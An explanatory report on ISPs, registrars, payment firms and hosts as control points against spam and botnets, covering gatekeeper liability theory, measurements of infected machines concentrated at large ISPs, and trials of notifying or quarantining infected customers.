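# Internet providers, registrars, payment processors and cloud companies as security control points

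## What is an intermediary control point, and why look there?

In the study of online abuse, an intermediary is a firm whose services abusers use but which does not itself commit the abuse. Examples include internet access providers, domain registrars, hosting companies, banks and card networks. A spammer or fraudster usually needs several of them at once, and any one of them can interrupt the business by refusing service. Since the 2000s, security researchers, economists and lawyers have therefore studied these firms as control points, which are places in a chain of services where someone could see harmful activity and stop it.

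### One email, from a botnet to a bank in Baku

Spam is a good example of the chain because researchers have traced it as far as the payment. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) describes the path of one email advertising Viagra, which the Grum botnet delivered on October 27, 2010. A botnet is a network of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely, and many are computers in homes and small businesses. Home computers connect through an internet service provider (ISP), which here means a company that sells internet access to homes and businesses, not a hosting company. Everything an infected machine sends must cross the ISP's network, so the ISP is the first firm that can notice the problem and disconnect the machine.

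The email showed a picture of pills with their prices, and clicking on it led to a website. The website needed a domain name, which someone had registered nine days earlier through Reg.ru, a Russian registrar. A registrar sells and manages domain names for customers, while a registry runs a whole ending, such as .com or, in this case, .ru. If the registrar suspends the name, the link stops working in every copy of the email. The name also needed a name server, the machine that translates a domain name into a numerical address, which in this case was in China.

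The address belonged to a machine in Brazil. Websites run on servers, and a hosting company, or host, rents out servers and can switch them off. Some hosts sell "bulletproof hosting", promising to ignore complaints about abuse. Spammers also hide their servers behind relays, often thousands of hacked computers, so the machine identified in a complaint may not be the one that runs the shop's website.

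The shop, Pharmacy Express, belonged to Mailien, a Russian affiliate program. Affiliate programs run online stores and pay spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50%, on the sales they bring in. At checkout the buyer moved to a payment page on yet another machine, in Turkey. The buyer's own bank, called the issuing bank, then transferred the money to the acquiring bank, which provides the merchant's account for receiving card payments. For this sale, the acquiring bank was Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks. It sets contractual rules for its member banks and can fine or expel a bank that breaks them. Merchants often also hire a payment processor to handle the technical side. Ten days after the sale, the tablets arrived in a padded envelope from Chennai, India.

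For artificial intelligence, the corresponding firm is the compute provider, which rents out the chips used to train or run AI systems.

### Why not the owner of the infected computer?

The sale involved firms or machines in six countries, and no single police force had authority over more than part of it. The owner of the infected computer is much easier to find, so asking that person to clean it up seems the natural remedy, and it was common for years.

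Relying on owners to secure their own computers creates an externality, a cost that a decision puts on people who have no part in it. An owner who skips a security update saves a few minutes. If the machine then joins a botnet, strangers receive the spam and other people's mail companies pay for the filters. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separates the direct costs of such crime from its indirect costs and from the cost of defending against it. An owner whose computer merely relays spam may bear little of any of them. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, by van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), notes that owners often do not know their machines are infected. It cites estimates that around 5% of all connected machines were infected, and describes information campaigns for users as useful but insufficient.

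According to Moore, Clayton and Anderson, in *The Economics of Online Crime*, the economics of security took off as a field in 2001 with the observation that poorly aligned incentives explain security failures at least as often as technical factors do. If so, giving owners better advice doesn't solve the main problem, because they still gain almost nothing by following it.

Researchers turned instead to firms that serve many owners at once. Van Eeten and Bauer had earlier looked at an ISP with over four million customers. At an infection rate of 5%, such a company would have about 200,000 infected machines on its network, and it already has a contract with each owner. Legal scholars reached the same conclusion by a different argument, which MacCarthy (2010) sets out. Governments cannot easily find wrongdoers on the internet but intermediaries can, so the intermediary is the "least-cost avoider",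 the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. Governments also have limited means of their own. David Clark's *Control point analysis* lists law, regulation, procurement and research funding among their tools, whereas ISPs and other private firms shape the network itself, for profit.

The profit motive matters because an ISP that phones its infected customers faces the same externality. It pays for the calls, but most of the benefit goes to people on other networks. It still has some reasons to act. If other networks blacklist the ISP and refuse its mail, its customers ring to complain, and support calls are expensive. Van Eeten and colleagues describe ISPs as having incentives both for and against acting, and they found that ISPs of similar size in the same country could differ tenfold or more in the number of infected machines.

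### Kraakman's conditions

The legal theory is older than the commercial internet. *Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), examines when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman called this gatekeeper liability. It penalises private parties who could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation but did not.

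Kraakman named four conditions under which forcing someone to be a gatekeeper makes sense. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes them and argues that many internet disputes suit the same framework. They are, in plainer words:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
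3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever other suppliers the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Spam from abroad meets the first condition fairly easily. The second is more debatable, since blacklists give ISPs a private reason to act. For online platforms, Spier and Van Loo (2025) challenge the view that market incentives suffice, partly because platforms can have financial reasons to allow bad actors. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A registrar that suspends every spammer's domain the day it appears still fails as a gatekeeper if the spammer can buy another elsewhere that afternoon.

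The fourth depends on what the law requires of the firm, and Kraakman distinguished several roles. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer turns away customers who look bad on some simple measure. A chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, as an auditor does. Most of the firms behind the Viagra email could at best be bouncers, since they sell a cheap standard service to very many customers. Zittrain similarly says it would be "no easy task" for operators of online message boards to judge the truth of what their users post. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper who must suspect everyone becomes harder for honest customers to deal with.

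### Concentration, ability and replacement cost

Three measurable properties decide whether an intermediary could make a difference.

Concentration, the share of an abuse that passes through the few most-used providers, determines how many firms have to cooperate. In data from van Eeten and colleagues, 50 ISPs accounted for over half of the addresses that sent spam worldwide. Levchenko and colleagues traced 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied to a handful of banks.

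The ability to see and act varies along the chain. An ISP can see that a customer's line is sending bulk mail, but it cannot see the eventual sale. A registrar knows little beyond a name and a customer account, although it can make the name stop working. An acquiring bank sees the money and a code on each card transaction that indicates the type of goods. Most of those codes were correct in the purchases that Levchenko and colleagues made. A firm may also do far less than it could. The ISP with four million customers was contacting around 1,000 of them a month, when even a 1% infection rate would have meant 40,000 infected machines.

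Replacement cost is the time and money an abuser needs to find another provider after losing one. Levchenko and colleagues divide the damage from an intervention into the expense of acquiring an equivalent resource and the revenue the spammer loses in the meantime. Both are small when good substitutes are plentiful.

A chokepoint is a control point that few firms hold and that abusers cannot quickly or cheaply replace. Writers on cybercrime have often overlooked the second condition. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reviewed the literature and found many authors who discovered a concentration and then suggested it was a good place to intervene. It points out that concentrations often arise because criminals are economically efficient. If most spammers use one host because it is slightly cheaper than fifty others, its large market share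 reflects that lower price, and closing it would cost them the small difference.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that all the leading providers of some service cut off their abusive customers once every 90 days. Let *s* be the share of the abuse that these providers carry and *d* the number of days an abuser needs to replace them. The share of business that abusers lose is then

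*s* × *d* / 90.

| Share carried by the leading providers (invented) | Days to replace them (invented) | Business lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | about 1% |
| 60% | 1 | under 1% |
| 60% | 60 | 40% |
| 95% | 60 | about 63% |

If a few providers handle 95% of the abuse but abusers can replace them in a day, cutting the abusers off barely affects them. They lose two-fifths of their business if those providers handle only 60% of the abuse but finding a new one takes two months. A study that measured only concentration would wrongly rank the first case as the better control point.

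The formula assumes that the providers find every abusive customer. If they find half, and the other half carry on undisturbed, the 40% falls to 20%, so the result depends on the providers' ability to see and act. The formula also counts lost time but not money. Suppose an abuser earns $1,000 a day, or $90,000 over the period. In the first row of the table, the interruption costs $950. If opening a new account also costs $5,000, the loss rises to $5,950, or nearly 7%, so a high fee can partly substitute for a long delay. Finally, the formula assumes that the other providers can't take on the extra business while the abuser looks for a replacement. If they can absorb it at once, *d* is close to zero and so is the loss.

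Abusers may also change their method and keep the same provider. Displacement is the movement of abuse to another provider or method after an intervention. Van Eeten and colleagues saw it when ISPs blocked customers' machines from sending email directly to the rest of the internet. In some cases, outgoing spam dropped briefly but returned to its old volume within about a month, because the infected machines had started sending through the ISP's own mail servers. Sometimes the replacement involves no firm, so a count of competing providers would miss it. Zittrain observed that newer file-sharing networks often had no central website or service to shut down.

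### Could a firm stop it, and should it have to?

All three properties are matters of fact that help establish whether a firm could stop an abuse, but not whether it should have to. Van Eeten and colleagues, whose data strongly support the view that large ISPs are control points, wrote that ISPs are not the source of the externality and would bear substantial costs if they had to absorb it. Some economists had already proposed making ISPs liable for infected machines. Van Eeten and colleagues left that choice to policymakers, who would have to weigh the costs and benefits for ISPs, their customers and society at large.

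Gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, as Laidlaw (2010) notes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*. The case for burdening them is generally that they are well placed to prevent it, and people can reasonably disagree about how much duty follows from that. Laidlaw also objects that traditional definitions of gatekeeping, including Kraakman's, focus on the misconduct of the people being controlled, with little regard for their rights. For example, an ISP that disconnects an infected computer also disconnects the household that uses it. She argues that the responsibility of a search engine or an access provider should grow with its influence over public debate, which neither concentration nor replacement cost measures.

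In *Beyond Gatekeeping*, Thompson (2015) proposes judging intermediaries that host other people's content by the reasoning behind their decisions, not the outcomes. By that standard, a host that mistakenly removes a lawful page may still have met its responsibility if it inquired carefully first, and a host that removes a page on a rumour may not have, even if the page was unlawful.

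## How concentrated are infected machines among internet providers?

An internet provider can only deal with infected machines on its own network, so its value as a control point depends on how many are there. By 2010, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands had begun to involve providers in fighting botnets, but as far as van Eeten and colleagues knew, nobody had measured what share of the world's infected machines these providers could reach.

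Van Eeten set out the assumptions behind the policy in the Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010). One is that the infected machines belong mostly to ISPs' customers rather than to universities, companies or hosting firms. Another is that the ISPs concerned are established businesses. The margins of the market have many small, short-lived providers, some of which tolerate crime, and a government would struggle to find them all, let alone persuade them. Finally, the policy assumes that ISPs could do more if they chose to, despite market pressures and legal requirements.

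Van Eeten and colleagues tested these assumptions with worldwide data. Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands led the work, but only six of the 200 ISPs studied were Dutch. Members of the same group published a separate study of the Dutch market in 2011.

### From spam messages to companies

There is no complete list of the world's infected machines. Researchers can find some of them by infiltrating a botnet's control servers and recording which machines connect. This produces few false alarms, but it covers only one botnet out of hundreds. The alternative is to look for machines that behave as infected ones do. Van Eeten and colleagues looked for machines sending spam, because botnets sent an estimated 80 to 90% of all spam at the time.

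The data came from a spam trap, an internet domain that exists only to receive spam. Nobody had published its email addresses or used them for real mail. Between 2005 and 2008, the trap logged 63 billion messages from about 138 million different IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet.

An IP address does not reveal which company sold the connection. The researchers first looked up the network and country each address belonged to when the message arrived, since both can change. They then took the 200 ISPs that a commercial market database listed in 40 countries: the 30 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and ten others, including Brazil, China, India and Russia. They matched every network that sent more than 0.5% of a country's spam to an ISP by hand. If one ISP had bought another, they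 assigned the acquired ISP's network to the buyer.

All other networks, such as those of webmail services, hosting companies and universities, went into a separate group. Networks like these send much of the spam that doesn't come from infected home computers, so separating them made the ISP figures more reliable.

### What an address can hide

The number of addresses the trap records can differ from the number of infected machines. Several computers in a home or office often share one address, so the trap records a single source however many of them are infected. Many ISPs also change their customers' addresses from time to time, so one infected computer can appear as several sources. At one ISP, the trap logged 1.13 addresses per subscriber in a single year, which is hard to explain unless addresses changed.

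Counting IP addresses underestimates the number of infected machines when several share an address and overestimates it when a machine's address changes. These errors partly offset each other, but to a different extent at each ISP, which could distort a ranking of ISPs.

Van Eeten and colleagues checked in two ways whether shared or changing addresses had distorted their results. First, they measured the volume of spam as well as the number of addresses. An address shared by ten machines should send a lot of spam, while ten addresses used in turn by one machine should each send little. Other researchers, who had taken over a botnet and could see the individual machines, had measured how quickly addresses changed in different countries. Spam per address was lower in countries where addresses changed faster, with a correlation of -0.88, so volume is a good guide to where the address counts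 are inflated. Second, they counted addresses day by day and averaged the results, because earlier research had found that changing addresses mainly distort counts over periods longer than 24 hours. The main patterns were the same on both checks.

Blocked mail ports are harder to correct for. Computers send email to outside mail servers through port 25, a numbered channel that many ISPs close to home customers. An infected machine behind such a block can't reach the spam trap directly. If it switches to the ISP's own mail servers, its address disappears from the data, but its spam still arrives and the volume check detects it. If it stops sending spam, it doesn't show up in the data at all.

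The researchers thought this bias tolerable because industry guidelines recommend blocking port 25, and an ISP that does so arguably deserves a better ranking. That is fair for measuring spam but too generous for measuring infection, since an infected machine behind the block still belongs to the botnet and can steal passwords or attack websites.

### Half of the sources at 50 companies

Over the four years, the 200 ISPs accounted for 63 to 69% of all spam-sending addresses worldwide. Within the 40 countries, their share was 77 to 82%. Most infected machines were therefore on ISP networks, as the policy assumed, but the share varied by country. In Israel, Turkey and Italy, more than 96% of spam-sending addresses in 2008 were at ISPs, compared with about 42% in Canada, possibly because Canada has a large hosting industry.

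Infected machines were more concentrated among ISPs than van Eeten and colleagues had expected. Ten ISPs held around 30% of the world's sources in 2008, and 50 held over half. The other 150 added only eight percentage points. Estimates of the number of ISPs worldwide ranged from 4,000 to 100,000. The top 50 were large, well-known firms that a regulator could easily contact.

The true concentration may have been higher, because the researchers ranked only ISPs in their 40 countries. If an ISP elsewhere had more infected machines than one of the 50, swapping it in would raise the group's share.

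The OECD published an extended version later in 2010, with data to 2009. It drew on 109 billion messages from 170 million addresses, according to Computerworld Australia. The 50 leading ISPs again had around half of the infected machines. *OECD Study Nudges World Broadband ISPs to Crackdown on Botnets and SPAM* (MarkJ, 2010) reported that the share of all 200 varied a little more over the longer period, between 60 and 74%. Over those years the number of infected machines was roughly stable in the 40 countries but grew elsewhere, so the findings may have become less representative of the world.

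The original study includes a warning against generalising to other kinds of abuse. Bulletproof hosting, for example, relies on a few uncooperative firms, so good conduct by the 50 largest companies would do little to reduce it.

### Large numbers or bad practice?

An ISP with more customers will have more infected customers, other things being equal, so the 50 most infected ISPs are not necessarily the 50 most careless. In the data for 2005 to 2008, differences in subscriber numbers accounted for about 43% of the variation in the number of spam sources between ISPs, when both were measured on a logarithmic scale.

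The 200 ISPs had nearly 90% of the market in the countries covered, according to Computerworld Australia, and around 80% of the spam sources there. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the spam sources include machines at universities and hosting companies, which aren't part of the home internet market. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the ISPs had more than their share of infections, and they had so many infected machines largely because they had most of the customers.

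Van Eeten and colleagues found that larger ISPs had slightly fewer sources per subscriber on average (a correlation of -0.17). Many people in the industry had believed that big ISPs were worse than small ones, and Moore, Clayton and Anderson had argued that very large ISPs escape pressure from their peers because no other network can realistically cut them off. Van Eeten and colleagues suggested that insiders had been misled by seeing the same big names on every list of worst offenders.

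A second piece of evidence on size is the paper's finding that a 1% rise in subscribers goes with a rise in sources of 0.56% at small ISPs and 0.43% at large ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures are standardised coefficients, which depend partly on how much the ISPs within each group vary in size and so don't translate directly into percentages.

An example with invented numbers separates the question of whom to approach from the question of whom to blame.

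| | Large ISP (invented) | Small ISP (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of customers infected | 1% | 10% |
| Infected machines | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Machines cleaned if infections halve | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The large ISP has four times as many infected machines, but a customer of the small one is ten times as likely to have an infection. If an official has time to negotiate with only one company, it should be the large one, because halving its infections would clean 40,000 machines, as many as halving infections at four companies like the small one. Concentration reduces the number of negotiations, but someone still has to help 40,000 households clean their machines.

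To judge blame, suppose that 3% is a normal infection rate. At that rate, the large ISP would have 240,000 infected machines, but it has 80,000. The small ISP would have 6,000, but it has 20,000. By this standard, the large ISP is doing well, even though it tops the list. But the rates could also mislead. If the large ISP blocks port 25, and the block hides nine out of ten infected machines from the spam trap, its true infection rate is 10%, the same as the small ISP's.

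In all four years, 34 ISPs were among the 50 with the most sources. Size may explain this, because big companies tend to stay big. When van Eeten and colleagues ranked the ISPs by sources per subscriber, 28 were in the worst 50 every year. Size explains that result less easily, which suggests that some ISPs had lasting problems of their own.

### How much freedom do ISPs have?

Among ISPs with about the same number of customers, the number of infected machines typically varied by a factor of a hundred. Within a single country, such as the United States or Germany, it still varied by a factor of ten or more. The Internet Governance Project's summary of the OECD version mentions only a tenfold gap, but that is for ISPs of similar size that also work under similar conditions. These differences suggest that neither competition nor the law dictated how much ISPs spent on security. If either had,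 ISPs of similar size in similar markets should have had similar results.

Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that ISPs have considerable discretion. This seems right, but the hundredfold range overstates it, because some of the variation comes from port blocking and from differences among customers. Infections were more common where people used more pirated software and less common where education levels were higher, although neither pattern held in every statistical model. Average revenue per customer made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that only expensive ISPs can afford good security.

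The evidence that governments can help was limited. The researchers had no direct measure of botnet policy, so they used membership of the London Action Plan, an international network for enforcing anti-spam laws, as a rough proxy for a government's commitment. In a simple comparison, ISPs in member countries had fewer sources per subscriber. That result held in one fuller model, but in another it depended on a country's levels of education and software piracy. Signing the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime made no significant difference once other factors were controlled for. iTnews' *Fifty ISPs harbour half the world's zombies* reports, from the OECD version of the study, that infections were lowest in countries where governments and ISPs worked together, such as Japan and Finland. But countries that sign such agreements or work with ISPs may also differ from others in ways that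 nobody measured.

The ISP with over four million customers, which van Eeten and Bauer had studied earlier, was contacting only about 1,000 of them a month. If 5% of its customers were infected, it would have needed almost 17 years to reach all 200,000 at that pace. Even if only 1% were infected, it would have needed more than three years. Both estimates assume no new infections.

The comparison is rough because the 5% was a general estimate for all connected machines, nobody had measured the rate at this company, and some customers would have removed the infection without a call. But even if the true rate were well below 5%, the ISP would have reached only a small fraction of its infected customers. For 1,000 contacts to cover everyone infected in a given month, the rate would have to have been 0.025%, a two-hundredth of the usual estimate.

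Asghari's thesis, *Botnet Mitigation and the Role of ISPs* (2010), uses the same spam data. It argues that most ISPs weigh the risk of blacklisting against the cost of support calls and act only against the most aggressive machines. According to MarkJ, the OECD version warns that support costs can quickly exceed the profit on a subscription.

### Three large ISPs in the Netherlands

The global data showed that similar ISPs performed differently but gave little idea why. *Internet Service Providers and Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Asghari and colleagues, 2011), commissioned by the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, looked more closely at the Netherlands. The largest Dutch ISPs, which together held over 90% of the market, had already signed a covenant to fight botnets on their networks.

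This time the researchers combined three sources: a large spam trap; DShield, a system that gathers reports of attempted intrusions from many networks; and a set of sinkholes for Conficker, a widespread malicious program. A sinkhole is a server that replaces a botnet's control server, so that infected machines contact the researchers instead. Together, the sources contained 1.1 million Dutch addresses, about 900,000 of which belonged to ISPs.

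Dutch ISPs usually let customers keep the same IP address for a year or longer, so counting addresses gave a better estimate of the number of customers there than in most countries. The researchers allowed for some double counting and estimated that 450,000 to 900,000 subscribers had infected machines. The Internet Governance Project's *Dutch Study* gives this as 5 to 10% of all Dutch broadband subscribers in 2009 and describes the rates in most other Western countries as similar. A Dutch government report, NCSC's *Nadere analyse Pobelka-botnet* (2013), dates the observations from January 2009 to June 2010, so the estimate may cover a somewhat longer period than 2009 alone.

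This figure counts everyone whose machine was part of a botnet at some point in the period. It therefore implies a lower level of infection than the estimate that 5% of machines were infected at any one time. For instance, if each infection lasted a month and nobody had more than one, 5 to 10% over a year would mean only 0.4 to 0.8% at a given moment. However, the three sources would have missed many infections. Even at 0.4%, an ISP with four million customers would have 16,000 infected machines.

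Among the three large ISPs in the Netherlands, the worst had up to three times as many infections per subscriber as the best. All three operated under the same rules and in much the same market. When researchers asked about the gap, the companies said their customers were similar too and pointed to differences in how they dealt with infections.

The Internet Governance Project describes the system at the ISP with the lowest rate. Software read abuse reports in real time and checked whether each was a false alarm. Once the evidence against a customer passed a threshold, the system contacted the customer and moved the connection into a walled garden, a restricted network where an ISP keeps infected customers until the problem is dealt with.

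Only the best-performing ISP had a full quarantine network. It could restrict a customer's web access without cutting off the telephone and television service that many households bought over the same line, and customers could release themselves after cleaning the machine. An ISP without such a system has to cut off everything, so it will wait for much stronger evidence before it acts.

Automation costs money to set up, but handling each infected customer is then cheap, which weakens the main reason for ignoring them. This could explain why large ISPs, which had more reason to automate, did slightly better in the global data. It may also explain why cable companies, whose networks often include automated management, had somewhat fewer infected addresses than telephone-line providers.

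The explanation is plausible, but it is based on three companies and their own opinions. An ISP that invests in quarantine may also have a better abuse team or more careful customers, and this comparison can't separate their effects from those of quarantine. Later trials tested quarantine directly.

### From spam to cameras and routers

Spam became a poorer guide to infections after 2010. According to figures from the security company Symantec, cited in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016), monthly spam fell from a peak of 6 trillion messages to just under 1 trillion by 2012. Botnet operators were finding other uses for infected machines, and would soon start infecting other kinds of machines.

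In 2016, malware called Mirai began to infect routers, cameras and other devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. It looks for new devices to infect by sending requests to random internet addresses in a recognisable pattern. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) tracked infections at 342 ISPs in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020 by looking for this pattern in traffic to unused addresses, which should receive none. According to *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, over 87% of the affected devices were in broadband networks.

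The results were much like those for spam. Subscriber numbers explained 55% of the variation in infections between ISPs, yet infections at ISPs of similar size could differ by a factor of a thousand. Noroozian and colleagues also had better evidence on the reasons for these differences. ISPs in the top quarter for reducing other malicious software on such devices had 48% lower Mirai rates than those in the bottom quarter. Closing the channels through which Mirai spreads had no significant effect. The data could not separate an ISP's work from that of its customers, but they suggest that general diligence in cleaning up abuse lowers infection rates.

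KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in October that Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's leaked code, controlled an estimated 300,000 devices, mostly home routers, security cameras and video recorders. Its operators use it to flood targets with junk traffic, and one flood that month reached a record 29.6 trillion bits per second.

Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the Australian ISP Global Secure Layer, analysed an October 8 attack on a service his company hosts. When he ranked networks by the traffic they sent, 11 of the top 20 were ISPs in the United States. Among those 11, AT&T's customers sent the most traffic by far, followed by those of Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon.

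The ranking measures traffic in a single attack. One camera on a fast line can send more than several on slow ones, so countries with fast connections will rank higher than their number of infected devices would suggest. The ranking also doesn't adjust for how many customers each ISP has. As with the invented large ISP, AT&T's position makes it the obvious company to call first, but isn't evidence that it neglects security.

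Spam from a home computer mainly harms strangers, but Aisuru's floods are now large enough to slow connections for other customers of the ISP they come from. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that ISPs now routinely see outgoing attacks of more than a trillion bits per second, which can disrupt their operations. Comcast replied that its network was handling the traffic. If Dobbins is right about the trend, ISPs have a stronger reason of their own to act than they had in 2010.

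The OECD version conceded that botnets might move elsewhere if the 50 leading ISPs did more, but argued, in a passage that iTnews quotes, that millions of infected machines are much harder to move than the servers that control them. Events in 2025 fit this argument quite well. In August, US authorities charged the alleged operator of the Rapper Bot botnet and seized its control servers. Its rival Aisuru and other botnets quickly took over the abandoned devices, which stayed in the same homes, on the same ISPs' networks.

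ISPs can still find infected devices after a botnet changes hands, but removing an infection isn't enough if the device remains vulnerable. According to Dobbins, a cleaned device usually becomes infected again within minutes of going back online.

In May 2026, Dutch police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre announced that they had taken down the Asocks botnet, which consisted of at least 17 million consumer devices worldwide (NL Times, *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers*, 2026). That is more than 50 times the estimate for Aisuru, but a worldwide total is not enough to determine how many ISPs would need to cooperate. To find out whether 50 ISPs still have half of the infected machines, someone would have to match the addresses to ISPs again, as van Eeten and colleagues did for 2005 to 2008.

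## What happens when internet providers notify or quarantine infected customers?

An ISP that knows a customer has an infected device can send a warning, usually by email, or put the connection in a walled garden until the customer has dealt with the problem. In 2017 a group at Delft University of Technology began working with European ISPs to measure how often each method removes the infection.

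### From abuse report to landing page

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* describes the process at an ISP with several million customers. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on compromised machines, sends the ISP a daily list of addresses on its network that seem to be infected. Some of the addresses come from sinkholes and others from honeypots, which are decoy machines that wait for an attack. The ISP looks up which customer was using each address and, if the customer is a household, moves the connection into the walled garden.

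Once the ISP quarantines a customer, trying to visit any website outside a list of 41 leads to a landing page that explains the infection and how to remove it. The ISP also emails the customer the same text. The 41 permitted sites include antivirus tools, Microsoft updates, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. This is a strict walled garden, whereas a "leaky" one blocks only the parts of the internet that the ISP considers malicious.

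Customers can get out of quarantine in three ways. The quickest is to fill in a form on the landing page saying what they have done about the infection, which restores the connection immediately without anyone checking the answer. After two quarantines within 30 days, they can no longer use the form and have to ask the ISP's staff to release them. Customers who do neither get their connection back after 30 days.

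A provider's staff can't see whether a device is clean, so they find out that a cleanup failed only when the same customer turns up in a later report. Even if cleanup fails, quarantine interrupts contact between the infected device and whoever controls it.

### A trial with a control group

The Mirai study followed 220 customers of this ISP. The first 97 were in an observational study of everyone the ISP quarantined for Mirai between June and October 2017. A randomised trial then ran until April 2018. Of its 123 newly infected customers, 40 were quarantined, 40 received only an email, and 43 heard nothing for 14 days, a limit the researchers and the ISP agreed on for ethical reasons.

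The main outcome was the remediation rate, the share of customers whose infection was gone after 14 days. An infected device can drop out of the data for a few days, for instance because its owner is away, so the researchers kept watching for another 21 days. If a customer reappeared in the data during that time, they counted the infection as never having gone. This applied to about 15% of customers.

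| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Trial: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Trial: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Observational study: quarantine | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| ISP's cheaper brand: no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| ISP's business customers: no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

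Within two weeks, 92% of infections disappeared among quarantined customers, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice. Quarantine therefore removed about 18 of the 26 infections per 100 that would otherwise have lasted longer than two weeks. The ISP had to quarantine five or six customers for each additional cleanup. Quarantine also shortened the typical infection by 40 hours.

The groups were small. The percentages correspond to 37 of 40 customers and 32 of 43, so the approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3 to 33 percentage points. The effect was also significant in the paper's own test, which compares how quickly infections disappeared (p = 0.036). Quarantine probably works, but the trial is compatible with anything from one additional cleanup for every three quarantines to one for nearly forty.

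The paper concludes that emails had no observable impact, but that result is less certain than it is usually taken to be. The emailed group did only 3 points better than the group that heard nothing, but the same calculation gives a range from 15 points worse to 21 points better. Emails could have helped as much as quarantine seems to have, and a trial of this size might have missed the effect. Quarantine's 15-point advantage over email also falls just short of statistical significance on this measure.

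For the trial, the researchers helped the ISP rewrite its notice, replacing jargon such as "Telnet" with numbered steps. Quarantined customers who received the new version did slightly better than those in the observational study, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Infections that go away by themselves

Mirai usually runs only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. The researchers confirmed this by infecting seven devices in a laboratory and restarting them. Restarts probably explain much of the cleanup among customers who were not notified. They would also explain why infections lasted longer at businesses, which are less likely to switch off their cameras and routers.

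A restart doesn't fix the weak password that let Mirai in. When the researchers reconnected the seven devices to the internet, six were reinfected, after average times ranging from under two minutes to 47 minutes. Yet only five of the 97 customers in the observational study were reinfected in the following five months. Even in the group that wasn't notified, the devices counted as clean had not appeared in the data for at least three weeks. Something other than a restart must have protected them, but the researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

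Interviews with 76 customers offer a partial explanation. Of the 60 who remembered reading the notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password, and 23 had reset something. One said they had thrown the device away. But these actions can't explain why infections also didn't return in homes that had received no notice.

Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine told the ISP that they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. They took longer to get rid of the infection, but about 90% of them had done so within two weeks, much like everyone else. Almost half of them had also mentioned disconnecting a device, a crude remedy that works even if the customer has misdiagnosed the problem.

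### Does the result hold for other problems?

PC malware generally survives a restart, so it is a harder test of quarantine. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers at a European ISP between April and October 2017. Of these customers, 275 had Mirai and most of the others had PC malware such as Ramnit. After their first quarantine, 73% stayed clean for at least 30 days.

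Without a control group, this figure doesn't show how much of the cleanup would have happened even if no one had been quarantined. Some of it was probably automatic, because Windows updates include a tool that removes common malware. Subtracting the 74% from the Mirai trial would be wrong, because that rate depends on malware that a restart removes.

Two-thirds of customers released themselves from their first quarantine, and 71% of them were clean. Among customers released by the ISP's staff, who might ask for evidence such as a virus scanner's log, 75% were clean. The staff's checks seem to have added little, although customers who needed help may have started with more difficult infections.

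Letting customers release themselves worked less well the second time. Of the 195 customers who released themselves from a second quarantine, only 48% were clean. Those who failed to clean up had typically left within four hours, while those who succeeded and stayed clean had taken about eight. Some customers had evidently learned how to get out without removing the infection. Three went through quarantine seven times in six months.

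In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) followed 1,688 households with servers that answered requests from anyone on the internet. An attacker can send such a server a small request that falsely gives the victim's address as the return address, and the server sends the victim a larger reply. The weakness therefore mainly harms people outside the household.

The ISP's routine created something close to an experiment. It received a randomly ordered list of vulnerable customers every day but acted on it only once a week. Staff quarantined the first customers on the list until the walled garden reached its capacity of 100, emailed the next ones until they reached their limit for the day, and did not notify the rest. By January 2018, the problem had disappeared for 87% of those quarantined, 75% of those emailed and 53% of those not notified.

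The last figure overstates how many unnotified customers fixed the problem. Nearly 30% of them had appeared on the list only once, perhaps because someone had briefly connected a device at a friend's house, compared with less than 1% of notified customers. Without these one-time sightings, only about a third of the unnotified group would count as fixed. The ISP also didn't record changes to this group's IP addresses, so a server that moved to a new address looked fixed.

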